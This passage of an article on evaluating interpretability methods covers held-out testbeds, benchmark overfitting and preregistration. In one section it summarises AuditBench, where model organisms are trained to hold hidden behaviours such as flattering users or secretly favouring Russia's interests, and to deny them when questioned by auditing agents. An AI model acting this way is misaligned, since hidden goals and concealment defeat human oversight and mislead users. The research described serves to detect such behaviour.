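MIB's private prompts can't show whether a developer has tuned her method to IOI or to GPT-2 Small. To find out, someone has to test the method on a task or a model that she never used for tuning.

### How much does each extra task help?

In the earlier example, 20 equally good variants had true scores that varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the variant that did best on one task scored about 0.095 above its overall average. If the developer picks the variant with the best average over several tasks, this excess is smaller, because a variant that happens to suit one task usually doesn't suit the next. With T unrelated tasks, the excess shrinks by a factor of √T, to about 0.048 with four tasks and 0.024 with 16.

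Similar tasks help much less than unrelated ones. If a variant's advantages on any two tasks have a correlation of r, then T tasks are only about as informative as T / (1 + (T − 1)r) unrelated ones. At r = 0.5, 16 tasks are equivalent to about 1.9 unrelated ones, and adding more tasks can never raise this above two. A suite of sixteen rewordings of IOI would therefore have little variety.

### What can vary besides the task?

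A suite can vary along at least five lines, and methods or circuits have already failed along each of them:

- The task. A circuit that matters for IOI may matter just as much for unrelated tasks.
- The model's family and size. Exact edge activation patching did well on IOI in GPT-2 Small and badly in Qwen-2.5.
- The origin of the ground truth, which researchers can trace by hand, compile, or train into a network. Information flow routes did much better on a synthetic model than on trained ones.
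- The ablation. The published IOI circuit scores anywhere from below 0 to above 100 per cent.
- The metric. The Matching Pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction and poor features.

Inputs can also vary within one task and one model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They simplified one attention layer by keeping only the main directions in its activations, calculated from training sequences. With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A second simplification, which let the layer attend to only one position at a time, still agreed closely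 with the original on new patterns but diverged from it on deeper nesting, where the simplified model was slightly more accurate.

### How MIB chose its tasks

Mueller and colleagues added two little-studied tasks, the colour and science questions, to IOI and arithmetic because results on new tasks and models could confirm that earlier progress was real. They chose models in the same way, using the familiar GPT-2 Small and the less familiar Qwen-2.5, and added the larger Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. They concede that any such selection will be incomplete.

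Some combinations of model and task were impossible. GPT-2 Small gets only 6 per cent of the colour questions right and none of the additions, so it is tested only on IOI. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into single digits, so only Llama-3.1 is tested on arithmetic. If easy and hard science questions count as two tasks, the circuit track covers 11 of 20 combinations. If a method does well on IOI in GPT-2 Small and badly on the science questions, the cause may therefore be either the new task or the new model. The two little-studied tasks are also similar, since both offer four answers to choose from.

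### Choosing on one testbed and testing on the rest

The published scores allow a simple experiment. Suppose a developer picks the method with the lowest circuit-model distance (CMD, where 0 is best) on one testbed. How far behind the best method will it be on the others? Mueller and colleagues ran all ten methods on three of the language-model testbeds:

| She chooses on | Winner | Gap to the best method on the other two |
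|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 Small | Exact edge activation patching | 0.48 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, 0.31 on colour questions in Qwen-2.5 |
| IOI in Qwen-2.5 | EAP-IG, activations | 0.01 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, 0 on colour questions in Qwen-2.5 |
| Colour questions in Qwen-2.5 | EAP-IG, activations | 0.01 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, 0 on IOI in Qwen-2.5 |

The first choice turns out badly, although any of the four methods ranked just behind exact patching on GPT-2 Small would have been within 0.15 of the best on the other two testbeds. Adding one more model fixes the problem in this case. If the developer averages the GPT-2 score with either Qwen-2.5 score, she picks the activations version of EAP-IG, which is also the best method on the remaining testbed.

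One extra model is not always enough. Seven of the methods have scores on all 11 testbeds. If the developer holds out two of these testbeds, the easy and hard science questions in Llama-3.1, and chooses by the average over the other nine, the activations version of EAP-IG wins. It averages 0.041, compared with 0.047 for the inputs version and 0.060 for plain EAP with altered prompts. But on the two held-out testbeds it scores 0.30 and 0.37, while plain EAP scores 0.11 and 0.18. Also holding out the easy science questions in Gemma-2 removes the whole task, and the same method wins. So the method with the best average on eight testbeds, covering three tasks and all four models, still did poorly on science questions in Llama-3.1.

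A developer who tested only on IOI, in all four models, would do no better. She would rank the activations version first, the inputs version second and plain EAP third. On the other seven testbeds, the three methods' average scores are in the opposite order, although rounding could explain the smaller gaps.

The outcome also depends on which testbeds she holds out. In 44 of the 55 ways to hold out two of the 11, the inputs version of EAP-IG wins on the remaining nine and is never more than 0.05 behind the best method on the held-out pair. But when IOI in Qwen-2.5 is one of the two held out, plain EAP usually wins on the remaining nine, and it is 0.14 behind the best method on IOI in Qwen-2.5.

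These calculations only cover choosing among finished methods. A developer who is tuning a method has many more options, so she has more chances to find a setting that suits her testbeds and no others. In both cases, the remedy is to choose or tune the method on some testbeds and report results on others. She should hold out whole tasks and whole models, because two testbeds that share a task or a model may share its quirks. Once she changes the method in response to a result on a held-out testbed, that testbed has become part of the tuning.

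Other fields have not always followed this rule. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) notes that some researchers who trained programs to play Atari games chose their settings on the entire suite, while others chose separate settings for each game.

### The benchmark lottery

The choice of tasks in a suite can determine which model wins. Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked about 55 language models using their scores on every possible subset of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. In Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs, dropping one of the five tasks moved a model from outside the top three to first place.

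These rankings are of language models, but the MIB scores for interpretability methods show the same pattern. The activations version of EAP-IG comes third on average over all 11 testbeds, but first when the two that test Llama-3.1 on science questions are left out. Those two testbeds are similar, so including both counts one weakness twice. Dehghani and colleagues found the same flaw in an image benchmark where two of the 19 tasks, counting objects and judging distance, use the same pictures.

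More variety can make an overall ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024) compared 18 benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* and found that the more the tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more easily an irrelevant change could reorder the overall ranking. One such change, replacing some of a task's labels with random ones, shrinks the differences between models on that task without reordering them. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on one task and trails by 6 on another, so it leads by 2 on average. If half the labels on the first task become random, A's lead there falls to 5 points, and B is ahead by half a point on average.

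Interpretability researchers can cause the same problem when they choose the zero point for faithfulness. In the earlier IOI example, moving the fully ablated network's margin from 0 to −3.56 doubled the denominator. This would halve the difference between any two circuits' scores on IOI, and so halve IOI's weight in an average over tasks.

### Reporting more than an average

This instability is a reason to publish the score on every testbed rather than to use fewer tasks. Separate scores also show failures that an average hides. Plain EAP and the inputs version of EAP-IG have similar average scores over the 11 testbeds, 0.075 and 0.068. But plain EAP falls as much as 0.14 behind the best of the seven methods on a single testbed, while the inputs version never falls more than 0.05 behind. A researcher about to study an unfamiliar model may care more about the largest gap than the average.

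Resampling can show whether a lead depends on which testbeds happen to be in the suite:

1. Draw 11 testbeds at random from the 11, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate each method's average.
3. Repeat many times, and count how often the leader stays ahead.

The inputs version beats plain EAP in only about two-thirds of such draws, by an approximate calculation. Its lead comes mostly from IOI in Qwen-2.5, where it scores 0.02 and plain EAP scores 0.15. It beats NAP-IG, which scores neurons instead of connections, in every draw because it did better on all 11 testbeds. Resampling testbeds still understates the uncertainty, because the testbeds share tasks and models (four use IOI and five use Llama-3.1). Resampling whole tasks would be fairer, but MIB has only four.

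### Does it matter how the test models were trained?

Some suites use models with hidden behaviours instead of known circuits. Researchers deliberately train these models, called model organisms, to behave in a particular way, and then test whether an interpretability tool helps someone discover the behaviour. Such suites can also vary the training recipe.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a large Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which gives the model good answers to imitate, or KTO, which also penalises bad ones. Combining these options produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

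An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. In some runs it could only chat with the model, and in others it also had a tool. Five of the tools were white-box, meaning that they read or changed the model's activations. The table shows how much they changed the agent's success rate on average:

| Behaviour taught with | Trained not to confess with | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
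|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points higher |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | SFT | about the same |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

The white-box tools helped with only one of the four recipes. Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 of the models, all trained with SFT, so we would expect this result if they had tuned the tools to SFT. Models trained with KTO are harder to investigate, but that alone can't explain why the agent did worse with the tools than without them.

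Another possible explanation is that KTO removes the traces that white-box tools detect. A tool that makes the model continue many pieces of text, without using its activations, did only slightly worse after KTO, finding 82.6 per cent of the behaviours in document-trained models compared with 86.6 per cent after SFT. Tuning a second copy of the white-box tools on KTO models could separate the two explanations. Even without that test, a benchmark that used only document-trained models with SFT would have made the white-box tools look more useful than they are.

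Two later studies examined the recipes more closely. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were still much easier to find in some models than in others, and the method that made a quirk easiest to find often changed with the quirk or base model. Reshuffling the training data made little difference, so training noise probably doesn't explain these results, though they checked this for only one quirk.

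They also trained new models to imitate the answers of these 61. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations, led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the original models and 16.3 per cent in the imitators. A developer who tested her tool only on the originals would overestimate how well it works.

Some recipes instead make a tool look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published models, each of which follows a secret rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities. The logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words, tended to help more in finding the rule when a model's abilities had recovered more after retraining. This is a correlation, and it stood out for only one of the nine tools they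 tried.

### Keeping a suite fresh

Researchers can also overfit to a whole suite. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, combined eight datasets. Dehghani and colleagues report that entrants developed a set of very specific training steps known as "standard GLUE tricks". For example, they found that a model needed extra training on one of the datasets to do well on two others. Newcomers who didn't use the tricks were at a disadvantage even if their underlying method was better.

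Synthetic testbeds are easier to renew. Each round of SynthSAEBench could use new feature directions, trees and frequencies. New directions would reveal whether a method had been tuned to the old ones. Testing whether a setting such as Claude's step size of 0.3 works only at one level of overlap would also require changing the overlap.

A new version may also be harder or easier than the old one. When Szablewski and colleagues regenerated the training data for one quirk with a different procedure, the new models showed the quirk as often as the old ones, but it was harder to find with the tools. As with MIB's private test set, organisers would need to run the older methods on each new version.

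Running many tests takes a lot of compute, and exact edge activation patching was already too slow for most of MIB. Organisers could use a smaller suite that ranks methods in nearly the same order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that rankings from subsets of mid-range tasks had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, while the correlation for random subsets could fall to 0.54. But a subset that preserves the order of existing methods may leave out the only testbed on which a new method would fail.

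## Would preregistering evaluations help?

Held-out testbeds offer little protection if the developer decides which ones to report after seeing the scores. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, imagine a researcher who expects one technique to beat its rivals. It loses on three datasets, so he keeps looking until he finds three on which it wins. If he publishes only those three results, every number in his paper may be correct, but readers won't learn about the losses.

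Preregistration makes it harder to overfit a method to a benchmark. Before running a study, researchers put their hypotheses, settings and planned analysis in a dated public record. Sites such as the Open Science Framework timestamp the record, as van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) explain in *Preregistering NLP Research*. Researchers can still depart from the plan if they report what they changed and why. In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before anyone runs the experiments. If they accept it and the researchers follow it, the journal publishes the results whether or not the idea worked.

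### What does a private test set leave open?

A private test set stops a developer from seeing the test data, but she can still choose almost everything else. A registered plan can fix or reveal four more things:

- The number of trials. MIB's organisers see the circuit she uploads, but not the forty versions she may have tried first. A registered budget limits how much the best of many trials can inflate her score.
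- The primary metric. On MIB's private data, Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid method beat the baseline by CPR and tied with it by CMD. Seth and colleagues also note in *CircuitKIT* (2026) that different measures of a circuit need not agree, so a developer who hasn't named one in advance can emphasize whichever favors her.
- The baselines. *S^3martCirc* (2026) presents a new circuit-discovery method and compares it with six others on two familiar GPT-2 tasks. One rival normally prunes connections, and the researchers adapted it to prune whole nodes for a fair comparison. This is reasonable, but such a change could also weaken a rival, so it is better to settle it before seeing any scores.
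- Failed attempts. *Position* (2024) argues that researchers may quickly abandon a method that can't beat the best existing one, because they are unlikely to get it published. Suppose 20 groups each test a useless change, with a 5 per cent chance of a false success. On average one succeeds, and readers see only that one. If all 20 had registered, readers would see one success in 20 attempts, which is what chance predicts.

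A plan also separates predictions from explanations that researchers think of later. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports that a new method outperformed its rivals on IOI but did worse than ACDC on the greater-than task. The paper suggests that greater-than may be harder to learn because it has many correct answers. This explanation may be right, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had predicted the difficulty beforehand.

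### Trials in machine learning

Van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers in the main archive of language-processing research that mentioned preregistration, and two of these shared a plan of their own. They knew of no journal in the field that offered registered reports.

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 that reviewed papers before the researchers ran their experiments, following a small computer vision trial in 2019. *The pre-registration experiment*, the proposal for the 2020 workshop, says that researchers often leave out negative results, so other groups unknowingly repeat the same experiments. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 completed papers but doesn't count how many of the ideas worked. The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals, according to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*,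 one of which was about evaluating methods that measure which input features matter. The practice did not become standard, and *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues do not require preregistration.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents two short forms. Researchers fill out the first before training, stating their question, data, metric and baselines. They fill out the second before testing, stating the final model and settings, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already accessed the test data.

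Six PhD students tried the preregistration forms while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to a choice, and Hofman and colleagues think they would otherwise have tried both classification and regression and picked whichever performed better in training. One student discovered a better way to fill in missing values but kept to the plan. But when asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three of the six described going back to the test data. The study is too small to show how common this is, and it did not measure whether preregistered results hold up better.

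### Interpretability studies that registered predictions

At least eight 2026 papers on the inner workings of neural networks preregistered predictions. These predictions are about models and measurements, not whether a new circuit-discovery method outperforms others, so they show that preregistration is possible in the field but not how it would change a benchmark.

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, studied holonomy, which loosely measures how much a model's activation space twists around a point. He predicted that it would be larger on planes built from SAE features that are active at that point. Before inspecting 2,340 measurements from Gemma 2 2B, he fixed the analysis and the smallest difference that would count. Holonomy was about a quarter lower on the active-feature planes than on the controls. Without the plan, he could have claimed that he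 had expected this result.

Other papers also report failures:

- *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) tests whether measurements of a network's outputs track the damage from merging models. Of its 14 original predictions, seven held, four failed and three had split outcomes.
- *HiPACE* (2026) registered a formula for predicting feature absorption in SAEs, and got a negative result.
- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's pretraining, has a separate category for predictions that the researchers couldn't score, so a faulty measurement can't count as a success. The researchers also trained models with three extra seeds and left them unexamined for a later replication.
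- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how similarly different networks represent things, lists the outcome of every registered prediction.

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports a set of preregistered interventions on Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model, and labels later analyses as post hoc. The researchers learned that a pattern involving line breaks was specific to their first collection of texts by repeating some of the experiments on a second collection, not through preregistration.

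These papers can't show that registration makes research more reliable. As Hofman and colleagues point out, researchers who choose to preregister may already be more careful than others.

### A plan for testing a new circuit-discovery method

A developer could adapt Hofman and colleagues' two forms. Before tuning her method, she would register a plan like this one, with numbers that suit her own method:

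| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Tuning testbeds | IOI in GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5, colour questions in Qwen-2.5, and eight InterpBench models |
| Reserved testbeds | Arithmetic in Llama-3.1, easy science questions in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, hard science questions in Llama-3.1, eight other InterpBench models, and a new task in Llama-3.1 that someone outside the team writes after the plan's date |
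| Ablation | Replace every connection outside the circuit with its activation on an altered prompt |
| Threshold | Keep the top 1, 2 and 5 per cent of connections |
| Primary metric | Distance between faithfulness and 1, averaged over the three circuit sizes (lower is better) |
| Baselines | Plain EAP and both versions of EAP-IG |
| Tuning budget | Up to 50 configurations for each method, all logged, keeping the one with the best average on the tuning testbeds |
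| Final run | Ten seeds per method, with the same prompts for every method |
| Smallest difference that counts | 0.02, averaged over the five reserved language-model testbeds |
| Check on known circuits | Average AUROC on the reserved InterpBench models no more than 0.02 below the best baseline |

The plan specifies connections because many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each chosen component, including ones the method did not select. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this systematically inflates a circuit's apparent accuracy. The check on known circuits guards against a method that raises faithfulness without finding the mechanism.

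The new method has to beat all three baselines. If the developer named only the baseline that did best on the tuning testbeds, she might pick the activations version of EAP-IG, which did poorly on science questions in Llama-3.1. Her method could then win because of the baseline's poor performance.

For each seed, she calculates her method's average lead over each baseline. Suppose the ten leads over one baseline have a standard deviation of 0.025. The 95 per cent interval then extends 2.26 × 0.025/√10 = 0.018 either side of their average. Richards compared such an interval with a fixed threshold, and the same rule would work here:

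- If the average lead is 0.05, the interval runs from 0.032 to 0.068. It lies entirely above 0.02, so the method succeeds against that baseline.
- If the average lead is 0, the interval runs from −0.018 to 0.018. It lies entirely below 0.02, so the method fails.
- If the average lead is 0.02, the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.038 and the result is inconclusive.

With only five seeds, the interval would extend 0.031 on either side, and the result for a method with no lead would count as inconclusive. The developer should therefore estimate the noise on the tuning testbeds before choosing the number of seeds. The method fails the whole evaluation if it fails against any baseline or fails the check on known circuits. The interval covers only the variation between seeds, so she should also publish the score on every testbed.

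Before the final run, she registers the exact code and settings, and states whether anyone has already run the method on the reserved testbeds. The plan should also cover practical problems. *HiPACE* had to amend its plan to replace Gemma-2-2B, which requires users to accept a licence, with Pythia-160M. A plan can name a substitute model in advance and specify how to score a method that runs out of memory.

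### Is interpretability too exploratory?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote two statisticians, Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses ahead of time. The same is true of much interpretability research. Wang and colleagues could not have registered the seven classes of heads in the IOI circuit before finding them. But once they had the circuit, they predicted that GPT-2 Small would struggle when both names were repeated, and they could have registered that prediction before testing it.

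Researchers can explore freely, label that work as exploratory, and register only the predictions they will test on new data. Søgaard and colleagues worry that preregistration could become prestigious and push students towards safe, confirmatory projects. They would let researchers reclassify a study as exploratory when it departs from its plan. They would also require preregistration only where mistakes are seriously harmful, because errors in language-processing research usually do little harm and are easy to correct.

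Comparisons between methods are among the easier studies to preregister, because the tasks, metrics and competing methods already exist. They are also confirmatory, since calling one method better is a claim about how it will perform elsewhere.

### What if the researcher already knows the results?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nobody can stop a dishonest researcher from registering a finished study, or from registering several plans and citing the one that worked. Several of the 2026 papers kept their plans in their own code repositories, where researchers can change the dates. An outside registry prevents backdating, but it can't show that researchers hadn't already run the experiment.

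Registering a study after seeing its results is easier in computational work than in a clinical trial, where researchers can't see the outcomes before they treat the patients. A developer working with GPT-2 Small and a public set of prompts can run everything in private and register whatever worked. She may not think of this as cheating if she regards the first runs as a pilot.

The best answer is test data that did not exist when she registered the plan, so the plan above includes a task that someone else writes later. A private test set also works if the organisers score each entry only once. In Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue, a sceptic objects that requiring new data would allow only one preregistered study per dataset. The other speaker replies that whole fields overfit to shared benchmarks, so a demand for new test sets would be welcome. In circuit discovery, researchers can test a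 method on a new task without tracing its circuit by hand, because they can measure faithfulness without a reference circuit.

### Can registration fix a bad testbed?

Preregistering evaluations would not help. Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers can register a metric that poorly measures what they care about. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives an example from automated interpretation. In a test called fuzzing, a language model reads a description of an SAE latent and a text with some tokens marked, then judges whether those tokens fit the description. Chen examined stored tests for 500 GPT-2 Small latents on Neuronpedia, a public website. When a text activated the latent, the strongest activation was nearly always on the middle token.

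A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, where chance is 0.5. The language models scored 0.838. Preregistering a comparison of SAEs that used these tests would not remove the flaw.

The flaw may affect rankings less than scores. Chen also registered a test of whether a similar cue changed the ranking of 49 latents in a related task, and the result did not show that it did. The test used only one scoring model, so it doesn't rule out an effect with other models.

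A preregistered plan can at least require controls that would reveal such flaws. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score from a rule that doesn't use the description.

### Reporting results under every reasonable setting

A developer who hasn't registered a plan can report her results under every combination of settings that a reasonable researcher might have chosen. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. For example, three types of ablation, two units (components or connections), two metrics and two prompt orders give 24 combinations. The result depends little on these choices if her method leads in 23 combinations, but if it leads in only 11, a paper that reports just one favorable combination is misleading.

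The 24 results share a model and a task, so the 23 wins are not independent confirmations. An average over the whole grid can also mislead, because the correct circuit may depend on the ablation. The developer should therefore rerun her method for each type of ablation and publish all the results.

One assumption made a large difference in Chen's study. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens its tests marked, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. For texts that did not activate the latent, the marks' positions depended on a guess about the random seed. When Chen assumed random positions instead, the middle-token rule's score fell from 0.979 to 0.880. The rule still had a higher average score than the language models, but it beat them in only 523 of 1,001 runs.

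This kind of reporting is useful for exploratory work, and researchers can do it after a study is finished. But readers can't see testbeds or versions of the method that the developer leaves out, and she decides which settings count as reasonable. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations researchers tested and expect thorough robustness checks from studies without a registered plan. To report how many configurations she tested, a developer needs to have kept a log from the start.
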